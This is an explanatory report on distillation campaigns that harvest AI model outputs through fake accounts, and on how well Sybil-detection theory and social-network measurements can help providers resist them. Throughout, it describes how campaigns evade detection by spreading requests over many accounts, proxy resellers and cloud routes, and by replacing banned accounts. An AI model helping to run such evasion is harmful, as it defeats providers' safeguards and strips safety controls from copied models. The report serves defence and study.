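# Can AI providers stop rivals from copying their models through mass fake accounts?

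## Fake accounts, distillation and what it would mean to stop them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models over the internet. A customer opens an account, sends the model a text prompt and gets an answer, while the model itself stays on the provider's servers. All three companies have complained that rival developers collect these answers and use them to train their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of gathering over 16 million exchanges (prompts with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

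The complaint combines two subjects that developed separately. Computer scientists have studied fake accounts for more than twenty years, mostly on peer-to-peer networks and social media. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, is a routine technique that became a security concern only when competitors began doing it covertly and in bulk. How much the research on fake accounts helps against covert distillation depends on what a provider can observe and what would count as success.

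### Fake accounts

In this report, a fake account is one of many accounts that a single actor controls while pretending to be separate customers. Security researchers call such an account a Sybil. John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, introduced the term in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He credited Brian Zill with suggesting it and cited *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman treated for what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder.

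Douceur's paper is based on a distinction between an entity, whoever is at the far end of a connection, and an identity, the name that entity uses. When a computer system deals with strangers, only their identities are visible to it. Douceur worried about networks that protect a file by storing copies with several strangers. If one stranger is using all the names, that stranger holds every copy and the file is no longer protected.

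Someone harvesting a model's answers uses extra accounts to spread the volume, so that no single account looks unusually busy, and to keep the work going when the provider bans some of them. The accounts also hide where the requests come from, which matters because Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China.

Two kinds of abuse look similar to Sybil attacks but are different. In one, a thief uses a real company's stolen credentials, so a check on whether the customer exists will pass. In the other, a team of developers shares one premium subscription, which is the reverse of a Sybil attack because many people use one identity. Official descriptions of how rivals reach American models include both, and a method that looks only for groups of fake customers would miss them.

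### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a smaller one with little loss of performance.

The student's developer first assembles prompts, such as coding tasks, mathematics problems or people's real conversations with another model. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with as much as it can get of the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes before its final answer. It then throws out answers that are wrong, duplicated or badly formatted.

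Training on the remaining pairs works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software gives the student a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's next token slightly more probable. This lowers the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*) over all positions *t*, where *x* is the prompt, the *y*s are the teacher's tokens and *p* is the student's probability. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts of the same sort much as the teacher would.

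This is a loose use of the word "distillation". In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution. At each position in a text, the student might learn that the teacher gave 60% to one word, 25% to another and almost nothing to the rest. Commercial providers do not expose these probabilities, so outsiders see only the one word sampled at each position. This is presumably one reason they want so many exchanges.

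A teacher model can also help by grading the student's answers instead of supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric. Such grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training reinforces the ones that score better. The student has to generate these attempts itself. Lambert points out that this takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace the student's own attempts. A developer with access to a good teacher therefore saves a great deal of work but still needs chips and engineers.

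Most distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and Lambert calls synthetic data (text that a model wrote, used for training) arguably the most useful day-to-day method AI researchers have. Providers' terms of service have long prohibited using outputs to build a competing model. American academics and small developers worried about those clauses in 2022 and 2023, but according to Lambert no provider ever acted against the smaller players. A distillation campaign is an organised effort to collect a provider's outputs for training in violation of its terms. It uses the same technique as permitted distillation, so a provider looking for one has to infer its purpose from traffic that often resembles legitimate work.

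Distillation also differs from stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who copies the weights has the model itself, including abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. A distiller has only a sample of the model's responses to the prompts it sent, and must already have a capable student model to train on them. The result is also less certain, and Lambert mentions many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A company can try to prevent weight theft by guarding its servers, but a distiller uses the product roughly as sold. Because the distiller collects its data over days or months, a defence that only partly works can still make the copy worse.

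In both cases, the owner's external filters and account bans do not apply to the copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it, which is why the company treats copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

### Routes to a model and what each one reveals

The evidence a provider has depends on how a request reaches it. The most direct route is the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests under a key tied to an account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes campaigns that split their requests among the API and several other routes.

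| Route | How it works | What the model's provider can typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Software sends requests under an account's key | Content, timing, payment details and network address; little about the device, since the sender is usually a server |
| Subscription | A person pays monthly for a chat app or coding tool | Content, timing, payment and network address, plus some data on the browser or device |
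| Cloud platform | Amazon, Google or Microsoft offers the model within its own service | The cloud account or project and its requests, within the limits of the contract; the cloud company holds the billing and login records |
| Aggregator | One service passes requests to many companies' models | Content and timing under the aggregator's account; little about the customer behind it |
| Unauthorised reseller | A proxy network spreads its customers over a pool of accounts | Content and timing for what look like separate customers; payment and network data that belong to the reseller's fronts |

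The last row describes what the agencies and Anthropic call "transfer stations". Their operators open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and one pool of accounts can carry a laboratory's harvesting and ordinary people's questions at the same time. Relayed traffic is even harder to judge. A third party passes real users' requests to the provider's model and keeps the answers, so the prompts look human.

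Even on the direct route, the provider has limited information about who is using its model. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, lists the minimum a provider logs: which key sent a request, when it arrived, when the answer finished and, if the provider chooses to look, the text itself. The provider "sees keys, never workers", meaning it cannot see the programs or people sharing those keys. Payment, network and device data can only add to what it knows. Anthropic relied on such data in its February cases, where shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked accounts, and network addresses and request metadata pointed to particular laboratories.

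The content of prompts is often weak evidence of distillation until many accounts are compared. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability, suggest distillation much more strongly. But if a campaign divides its traffic among a direct API, two clouds and an aggregator, each company sees only part of it. The US agencies therefore recommend that providers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate what they see.

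Providers can apply some controls across platforms. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes a restriction on editing the conversation around Claude's encrypted reasoning. The restriction applies to accounts on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds as well as direct accounts. Anthropic also automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform or at Amazon or Google. This works for customers who declare the connection, but operators of fake accounts have good reason not to.

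Resellers save the exchanges that pass through them and sell the transcripts. Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought some from data vendors. A laboratory that trains on purchased transcripts has no account for the provider to ban, because the exchanges were never logged under its name.

### Four meanings of "stop"

Stopping copying in the strict sense means preventing every extraction. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will withdraw its API soon, and thinks that fully restricting distillation is close to impossible while an API is on sale. That seems right, since a distiller needs only the answers that honest customers pay for. The exception is a model that the public cannot buy. Anthropic reported that it had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it had not released to the general public. A provider that withholds a model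 in this way gives up the revenue from selling it to the public.

A provider might settle for catching campaigns early. It would then need to measure how many exchanges get through before a ban, and whether the ban ends the campaign or only removes one account. Khilar quotes a provider's statement that bans often come less than two hours after an account starts. That is fast for individual accounts, but Anthropic describes proxy networks in which a new account replaces each banned one. If replacements are cheap and plentiful, two hours per account may be enough for a campaign to succeed.

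Providers can also reduce the amount of data harvested, whether or not they identify the harvester. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods reduce it by around 90 to 99 percent. A campaign that would have collected 10 million exchanges would then still collect between 100,000 and 1 million. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same announcement, applies the figure to reasoning data, which distillers value most, so the harvest of ordinary final answers may have fallen by less.

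Sources disagree on whether the remainder is enough to train on. Lambert judged that the roughly 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected. Both can be true, because training a narrow skill takes far less data than training general competence.

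The most modest aim is to make copying too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. Anthropic promised no more than this in February, when it said it wanted attacks "harder to execute and easier to identify". A provider can raise the distiller's costs, as Anthropic did when it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, a change 许 reports. It can also make the copied responses less valuable by subtly altering what it sends to suspected distillers, as the US agencies suggest. Whether this works depends on the distiller's alternatives, such as another provider with weaker defences. Delay alone may also be useful if it keeps a dangerous capability with those who guard it for some months longer.

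Progress on one of these aims need not bring progress on another. A provider can ban fake accounts quickly without reducing the total number of outputs that rivals collect, and hiding the reasoning trace can make those outputs less valuable without catching anybody. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and chooses which measure to publish.

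### Why a small error rate can still mean many wrong bans

Any method of flagging accounts makes mistakes, and its usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are fake. The false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, which a provider needs to consider before banning them.

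Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fake, a base rate of 0.25%. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes, or 22,500. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 9,975 of the 9,975,000 honest accounts. Precision is 22,500 divided by 32,475, or about 69%, so nearly one ban in three would hit an innocent customer. If the false-positive rate rises to 1% and the detector still catches the same number of fakes, it wrongly flags 99,750 accounts, precision drops to about 18%, and more than four bans in five are mistakes.

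许 reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction classifier, a program that sorts suspicious requests from ordinary ones, below 0.1%, so 0.1% is a realistic figure to test. But the rate per account can be much higher than the rate per request. If each honest request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an account that sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that number, but a provider still cannot sensibly ban an account over one alarm.

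The provider can make its detection more precise by focusing on groups where fakes are common. Anthropic says that distillation-related abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. If 20,000 of the invented provider's fakes were among 1 million new accounts, about 65% of the new accounts flagged by the same detector with the poor 1% false-positive rate would be fake, up from 18%. The provider can also use a milder response than an immediate ban. Anthropic asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail, which inconveniences honest customers but lets them keep their accounts.

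This arithmetic doesn't show which customers would be wrongly flagged. Khilar's experiments include a legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over ten of its own keys, and its traffic looks exactly like a campaign's. A detector of coordination would probably flag customers like this one by mistake, and they also tend to be large buyers. Ten thousand mistakes among 10 million accounts would be harder to tolerate if most of them affected the same few thousand businesses.

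## What has been proved about detecting fake identities

Douceur proved in 2002 that on a network of strangers, one actor can always pose as many users unless a trusted authority vouches for identities or some very unlikely conditions hold. Later researchers partly got around this by analyzing the links between users, and proved limits on how many fakes would get through. Both lines of work began with networks that have no central operator. An AI company runs its own service, so some of the assumptions behind these proofs don't apply to it.

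### Douceur's argument

A computer can learn about an unfamiliar participant from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other unfamiliar participants. Douceur studied the last two in a network with no such authority. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a set time, nobody can flood the network, and cryptography prevents anyone from taking over another participant's identity. An attack that works under those conditions should also work on a real network.

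The only direct way to test whether two identities belong to different actors is to set a task that two actors could do and one could not. A computer checking identities might ask each one to answer at once, to store a large file, or to solve a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing. An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* different identities. If a puzzle takes an old laptop one minute, someone with 10,000 times the laptop's computing power can pose as 10,000 laptops. A puzzle hard enough to prevent this would also shut out the laptop's owner.

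The tests also have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise, an attacker can pass one test and reuse the same computing power for the next, so even a weak attacker can present any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored file. But the file has to fill most of an honest participant's disk for the test to work.

Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs *q* participants to vouch for it, an attacker who can get *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get multiple identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, it can present a new identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

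Douceur concluded that, to detect fake identities, a system without an authority needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. He thought no large system could meet these conditions. Puzzles can still limit an attacker, but Gupta, Saia and Young note in *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* that existing puzzle defences require honest participants to spend computing power in proportion to what the attacker spends.

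### Which premises fail for an AI provider

Douceur's theorem does not rule out a defence here, because it assumes there is no central authority, and the provider is one. It decides who gets an account, and every request passes through its systems. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) say in *SybilGuard* that a central authority can easily control Sybil attacks by demanding government identification or a payment for each identity, but that this may scare away many users.

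"Easily" seems too optimistic. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur doesn't explain how an authority can ensure that each actor gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. A provider that signs up customers online leaves much of this to banks, phone companies and identity-checking firms.

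Douceur warned about systems that rely on another organisation to tell identities apart. His example was a file-storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to file storage, would have undermined the scheme. An AI provider takes a similar risk if it treats a payment card as evidence of a separate customer, because banks want to know that somebody will pay and will issue several cards to one person.

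One company does all the testing, so it also avoids the problem of coordinating many testers. Unequal resources remain a problem, because a rival laboratory can spend far more than the poorest customer the provider wants to keep. Sign-ups also happen one after another, so a check is weak if a rival can reuse whatever it needed to pass. A fee works better because the same money can't be spent twice. It limits the number of accounts to the rival's budget divided by the price of each, but at a hypothetical price of $20, $1 million still buys 50,000 accounts.

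### Using the links between accounts

Social-graph defences rely on friendships being harder to obtain in large numbers than computing power. They represent each account as a point and each relationship of trust as a line. In this graph, *n* is the number of honest accounts, *m* is the number of links among them, and *g* is the number of attack edges, which are links between an honest account and a fake one. An attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to each other, but to increase *g* it must persuade real people to trust it.

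The defences exploit this with random walks. A walk starts at one account and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link. After enough steps, the chance of being at a given account depends only on its degree (its number of links), not on where the walk started. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to get within a small error of that state. Researchers call a graph fast mixing if its mixing time is O(log *n*), so it grows no faster than a constant times log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. Going from a thousand accounts to a million only doubles log *n*.

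A fast-mixing graph has no bottlenecks, meaning that no large group is connected to the rest by only a few links, but a large group of fakes with few attack edges creates one. If a walk of *w* steps starts from a randomly chosen honest account, the probability that it crosses an attack edge is at most *gw*/*n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges and *n* is the number of honest accounts. At each step, the chance of crossing any particular attack edge is at most 1/*n*, and adding these chances over all *g* edges and *w* steps gives the bound. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and ten steps, the bound is 1%. This is an average over honest accounts, and the risk is much higher for those next to an attack edge.

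**SybilGuard.** Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard for networks in which each user decides whom to accept. Every account fixes in advance which link a walk will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by, and no two arrivals share an exit. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. One account accepts another only if their walks meet. For honest walks to meet reliably, *w* has to be of the order of √*n* log *n*, for the same reason that a room of only 23 people probably contains a shared birthday. The walks of fake accounts have to come in through the attack edges, where they merge, and each edge has room for at most *w* distinguishable ones. This gives, with high probability:

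fakes accepted ≤ *g* × *w* = O(*g* √*n* log *n*)

The guarantee holds only if *g* is small compared with √*n* / log *n*. In a simulated network of a million accounts, *w* was 1,906, so about 500 attack edges could let in as many fake accounts as there were honest ones.

**SybilLimit.** Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the long walks with many short ones. Each account makes about √*m* walks of length O(log *n*), and two accounts match if any of their walks end on the same link. Some of these walks will stray among the fakes. To limit the damage, an account caps how many acceptances can depend on any one of its walks. The new guarantee is:

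fakes accepted = O(*g* log *n*)

The guarantee holds while *g* is small compared with *n* / log *n*. In the million-account simulation, each attack edge let in about 10 fakes, compared with nearly 2,000 under SybilGuard. The attacker now needed nearly 100,000 attack edges to get in as many fakes as there were honest accounts.

This result can be improved only slightly, since Yu and colleagues also proved that an attacker can always attach a constant number of fake identities per attack edge without noticeably slowing the graph's mixing. Any method that relies on mixing time alone will accept them, because the graph looks like an ordinary but slightly larger one.

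These results also measure success in a way that suits voting and file storage, where fakes do little harm as long as honest accounts clearly outnumber them, but a distiller does not need a majority. At ten fakes per attack edge, the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would need about 2,400 real customers to link to them. A provider with millions of customers could have that many fake accounts collecting its model's answers even if the theorem held.

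**SybilRank.** A company that can see the whole graph has a simpler option. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, described SybilRank, which starts from seed accounts that staff have checked and found honest. It divides a fixed amount of trust among the seeds and spreads it along the links. If *Tᵢ*(*v*) is the trust at account *v* after *i* steps and deg(*u*) is the number of links of account *u*, then:

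*Tᵢ*(*v*) = sum of *Tᵢ₋₁*(*u*) / deg(*u*) over all accounts *u* linked to *v*

SybilRank stops after *w* = O(log *n*) steps, gives each account the score *T_w*(*v*) / deg(*v*), and ranks accounts by score. Dividing by degree keeps honest people with few friends from looking suspicious and fakes with many links from looking trustworthy. If the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges fall at random, the guarantee is:

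fakes ranked above honest accounts = O(*g* log *n*)

Trust reaches the fake accounts only through the attack edges, so after a few steps the fakes as a group hold less than their share. An attacker can arrange the fakes' own links to concentrate that trust on a few accounts, so some may still rank high. Cao and colleagues meant human reviewers to use the ranking to decide where to look, and did not think an operator could pick a point in the list and ban everyone below it.

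### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose four honest accounts, A, B, C and D, are all linked to each other, and so are three fake accounts, X, Y and Z. One attack edge joins D to X. The provider knows that A is honest and gives it 108 units of trust, chosen to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

At step 1, A passes a third of its trust to each of B, C and D. At step 2, D sends 9 of its 36 units along each of its four links, including the one to the fake X. B and C send 12 units along each of their links. Step 3 repeats the process.

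| Account | Links | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score (step 3 ÷ links) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest seed) | 3 | 108 | 0 | 33 | 20 | 6.67 |
| B (honest) | 3 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 24 | 8.00 |
| C (honest) | 3 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 24 | 8.00 |
| D (honest) | 4 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 7.00 |
| X (fake) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Y (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Z (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |

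All four honest accounts rank above all three fakes. Stopping early matters because, with enough further steps, every account's score would approach 5.4 and the ranking would disappear.

Now suppose that B also links to Y, and C to Z. With three attack edges, the same calculation gives A a score of 4.50, the other honest accounts 5.25 each and the fakes 3.50 each. Every honest account still scores higher than every fake, but the gap between the lowest honest account and the highest fake shrinks from 4.67 to 1.00.

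If all three fakes then link to A, making six attack edges, the method fails. B, C, D, X, Y and Z all score 3.66, and A, the one account known to be honest, scores lowest at 3.38. Swapping the honest B, C and D with Y, Z and X respectively now leaves the graph unchanged, so no method that uses only the links and the seed could tell the two groups apart.

### What the proofs lose without each assumption

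According to *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013), detection methods rely on two main assumptions: fast mixing, which lets them recognise honest accounts, and a small number of attack edges, which lets them catch fakes.

Without fast mixing, honest people in a loosely attached community look like fakes. If X, Y and Z in the table were real customers who knew only D, they would still score 2.00, 1.50 and 1.50 and be at the bottom of the list. In SybilLimit, honest walks might not meet, so the proof would no longer guarantee that most honest accounts get in. Longer walks could fix that, but they also give fakes more places to register, so more fakes get through each attack edge.

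SybilRank copes somewhat better. Cao and colleagues argue that it only needs the honest region to mix faster than the whole graph, and they place seeds in every major community so that none receives too little trust. However, their theorem still assumes fast mixing.

Even with fast mixing, SybilLimit may reject some honest accounts, which would matter to a business. It is guaranteed to accept at least (1 − *ε*)*n* of the *n* honest accounts, where *ε* can be any constant above zero, though a smaller *ε* may require longer or more numerous walks. With an *ε* of 1%, it could wrongly reject up to 1% of honest accounts (false positives). In an introduction to the tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, an editor lists provable bounds on false positives and false negatives among the things the theory still needed.

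All three bounds grow with *g*, so they become useless when attack edges are plentiful. In the million-account network, SybilGuard has no bound above about 15,000 attack edges. Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013), in *SybilBelief*, cite one large social network that meets the assumption that attack edges are scarce and one that doesn't. Cao and Yang (2013), in *SybilFence*, observe that fakes can get past these defences by soliciting many links to real users, and they add users' negative feedback as evidence. *Integro* describes a system that predicts which real users are likely to become victims and gives their links less weight. Both changes seem sensible, but they make the result depend on how accurate the feedback or predictions are, which a theorem about graphs can't establish.

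The position of the attack edges matters as well as their number. SybilRank's theorem assumes that they are placed at random, but the six-edge example violates this assumption because three of them connect to the only seed.

The proof also assumes that the seeds are honest. If staff mistakenly give the 108 units to X in the graph with one attack edge, then after three steps Y and Z score 12, X and D score 6, and the honest A, B and C score 2. The bound depends on trust having to cross an attack edge to reach the fakes, but here it starts among them. SybilRank uses many seeds so that one mistake misplaces only a small fraction of the trust. Gong and colleagues spread suspicion from known fakes as well as trust from known honest accounts. In some of their experiments, the method tolerated errors in 49% of the starting labels, but this is not a proof, and the result depends on the networks they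 tried.

### The missing graph

A more basic problem for an AI provider is that it has no suitable graph. A business that buys API access has no reason to connect with the provider's other customers. Employees of one company may share a workspace, but separate companies mostly have no link, so trust given to one would not spread to the others. The honest region would consist of thousands of disconnected groups, which is very far from fast mixing.

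Providers do have other links between accounts, such as the shared payment methods in Anthropic's February cases, but these are signs of common control, not of an honest customer's trust. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier system, BotGraph, that similarly found spammers' webmail accounts through correlations in the internet addresses used to control them.

Linking accounts that share resources, such as cards or addresses, can work well when an operator reuses them, and it does not require friendships between users. But the guarantees of SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank do not apply to it. Those guarantees limit the number of fakes according to how many links the attacker can get honest people to make, whereas links based on shared resources appear only if the attacker reuses them. If a campaign's accounts had no visible resource in common, there would be no such links, and none of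 these theorems would limit how many accounts it could hold.

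## Measurements of graph and behavioural detection on social networks

The proofs about social graphs assume that honest users are densely connected to one another and that fake accounts struggle to befriend them. Around 2010, researchers began checking these assumptions on real networks and found that they often fail. Around the same time, Facebook and other companies were catching fake accounts by their behaviour, especially when many accounts did the same thing at once. An AI provider has no friendship graph, so it can learn more from the behavioural methods, although it lacks some of the signals that made them succeed.

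### How quickly real networks mix

SybilLimit's designers tested it with random walks of 10 or 15 steps, which they expected to be long enough that a walk's endpoint would hardly depend on its starting point. *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, by Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, calculates the length needed on 15 graphs, ranging from 4,158 physicists linked by joint papers to 1.1 million YouTube users.

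They relied partly on a number *μ*, the second-largest eigenvalue (ignoring signs) of the matrix that holds the probability of each step. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means that walks spread out slowly. If *ε* is the gap allowed between a walk's distribution and the one it eventually settles into, then:

mixing time ≥ *μ* / (2(1 − *μ*)) × ln(1 / (2*ε*))

For one sample of a million Facebook accounts, *μ* was 0.992, so getting within a fairly loose *ε* of 0.1 takes at least about 100 steps. It takes roughly 1,500 to 2,500 steps on LiveJournal, a blogging site, and 200 to 400 on several much smaller networks.

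Longer walks would weaken the defence, because SybilLimit accepts about one fake account per attack edge for each step in the walk. With 100 steps instead of ten, the accounts in Anthropic's February report would have needed links to only about 240 real customers, not 2,400.

Earlier experiments had looked better partly because the experimenters first removed users with few links. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, the gap after 100 steps fell from about 0.2 to 0.03. But this also shrank the graph from 614,981 people to 145,497, so a defence that worked this way would refuse to serve about three quarters of them. Earlier experiments also looked better because mixing time describes the worst starting point, and walks from most users mix faster. Even so, on most of the graphs the typical user needed more than 15 steps.

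The slow-mixing graphs also tended to be those where a link, such as joint authorship, means two people really know each other. Facebook mixed faster, but people there accept links more casually, which makes attack edges easier to get. A network that satisfies one of the two assumptions may therefore fit the other poorly.

### Honest communities that look like fakes

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard and SybilLimit with two similar schemes, SybilInfer and SumUp. They found that each scheme in effect ranks accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account, then applies a cutoff. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each, all four schemes ranked the trusted account's community first, but their rankings otherwise had little in common. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities,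 not designed to catch fakes, did about as well.

The schemes therefore have trouble telling fakes from honest strangers. To measure this, Viswanath and colleagues gradually rewired a network of 512 honest accounts into two communities, keeping the number of links the same. They attached 256 fakes through 40 attack edges and scored each scheme by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it ranked a random fake below a random honest account. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the scores of all four schemes fell close to that as the two communities separated.

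The same thing happened when they attached simulated fakes to eight real networks. The schemes tended to be less accurate on networks with stronger communities (a correlation of −0.81). On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, they let the simulated attacker choose links close to the trusted account. The score then dropped well below 0.5, which means the schemes were ranking fakes as more trustworthy than honest users.

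SybilRank's remedy of placing a seed in every community is practical for a social network with a few dozen large communities. An AI provider would need a seed in nearly every customer company, which is close to checking each company individually.

### Real fakes on Renren and Tuenti

Experimenters choose how simulated fake accounts behave. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) instead draws on data from about 660,000 real ones that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught and banned. More than 70% of them (80% by the paper's later count) had no link to any other fake.

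The fakes that did link to each other were still far from forming the tight clusters that the theory predicts. The largest connected group had 63,541 fakes, 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million attack edges. That is about 155 attack edges per fake, whereas SybilLimit's guarantee allows about ten fakes per attack edge, so it would have excluded nobody in this group. Yang and colleagues found that every group had more attack edges than internal links. Most of the internal links seem to have been accidental, because the operators' software looked for popular users to befriend and some of those users were other fakes.

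The sample included only the fakes that Renren caught. If its older methods mainly caught accounts that aggressively befriended strangers, the fakes in the sample would have more attack edges than typical fakes. Even so, a graph defence would have failed on several hundred thousand fake accounts.

Behaviour separated fake accounts from honest users much better. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 honest users, people accepted on average 26% of friend requests from fakes and 79% of those from honest users. A limit of 40 requests an hour caught about 70% of the fakes and no honest users. A simple rule that combined request rate, acceptance rate and how many of an account's friends knew each other caught 98.7% of the fakes, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Renren deployed an adaptive version in August 2010 and used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

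On a network with 120 million users, the 0.5% error rate would mean flagging about 600,000 honest people. The deployed version adjusted its thresholds as it ran, so its error rate may have been much lower, but Yang and colleagues do not report it.

SybilRank did well at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11.3 million accounts. Cao and colleagues ran it on the complete friendship graph as of August 2011, then had people inspect 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes with many real friends had ranked higher.

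Tuenti had been relying on user reports, and only about 5% of reported accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank's ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using reports. Tuenti also sampled the whole network to estimate how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but kept the figure confidential, so the share it found is not public.

Boshmaf (2016) later reported that Íntegro, which gives less weight to likely victims' links, reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. Precision can't exceed 100%, so a tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10% or less. The tenfold figure therefore can't apply to the bottom of the list in the 2011 trial.

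Tuenti's sign-up rules may help explain why a graph method worked there when Renren's fakes were so well hidden in the graph. Cao and colleagues point out that Tuenti was invitation-only, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. They also found dense connections among Tuenti's fakes. An AI provider that lets anyone sign up is more like Renren in this respect.

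Cao and colleagues also left very recent users out of the ranking, because new members have few friends and would look fake. Doing the same would leave a serious gap for an AI provider, because Anthropic finds distillation-related abuse concentrated among new accounts, and a campaign's operators may have collected what they want before their accounts are old enough to rank.

### Accounts that act in lockstep

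On Facebook, a page with many likes looks popular and reaches more people, so some businesses sell likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system Facebook built to catch these sellers. An account can like a page only once, so a seller needs many accounts to promote one page. Accounts are hard to get, so the seller reuses them across pages, and CopyCatch looks for this reuse.

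It flags a group of at least *n* accounts as suspicious if they all liked the same *m* pages and the likes for each page fell within a window of length 2Δ*t*. The windows for different pages can be months apart, so pausing between orders doesn't help a seller avoid detection. A looser version lets each account miss a few of the pages.

CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen likes and improves each guess over repeated rounds, because checking every combination of accounts and pages would take far too long. In each round, it finds the accounts that match a set of pages and times, shifts the times to take in more accounts, and swaps in other pages that the same accounts liked together.

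This limits what a group can do, even if each account looks normal. Beutel and colleagues give an example with *n* = 20, *m* = 5 and a one-week window, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts fills orders for 100 pages one after another. By their formula, the seller can place 5,824 of a possible 100,000 likes at once before matching the definition. A better strategy might allow more, but in 2013 nobody had a general solution to the underlying problem, which Kazimierz Zarankiewicz had posed in 1951.

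In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and all 22 had produced likes by deceit. With a sample this small, the true share among all the groups it caught could still be as low as about 87%. But only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts, so CopyCatch's precision as a detector of fake accounts would have been about 23%. Thirteen groups were real people whose browsers had a malicious extension, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery.

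Because a flagged account might belong to a real person, Facebook chose a penalty that would be tolerable if applied by mistake. It removed some of the account's recent likes and stopped it from liking pages for a month. A provider that finds coordinated traffic faces the same uncertainty, because some of the accounts may belong to customers whose keys were stolen.

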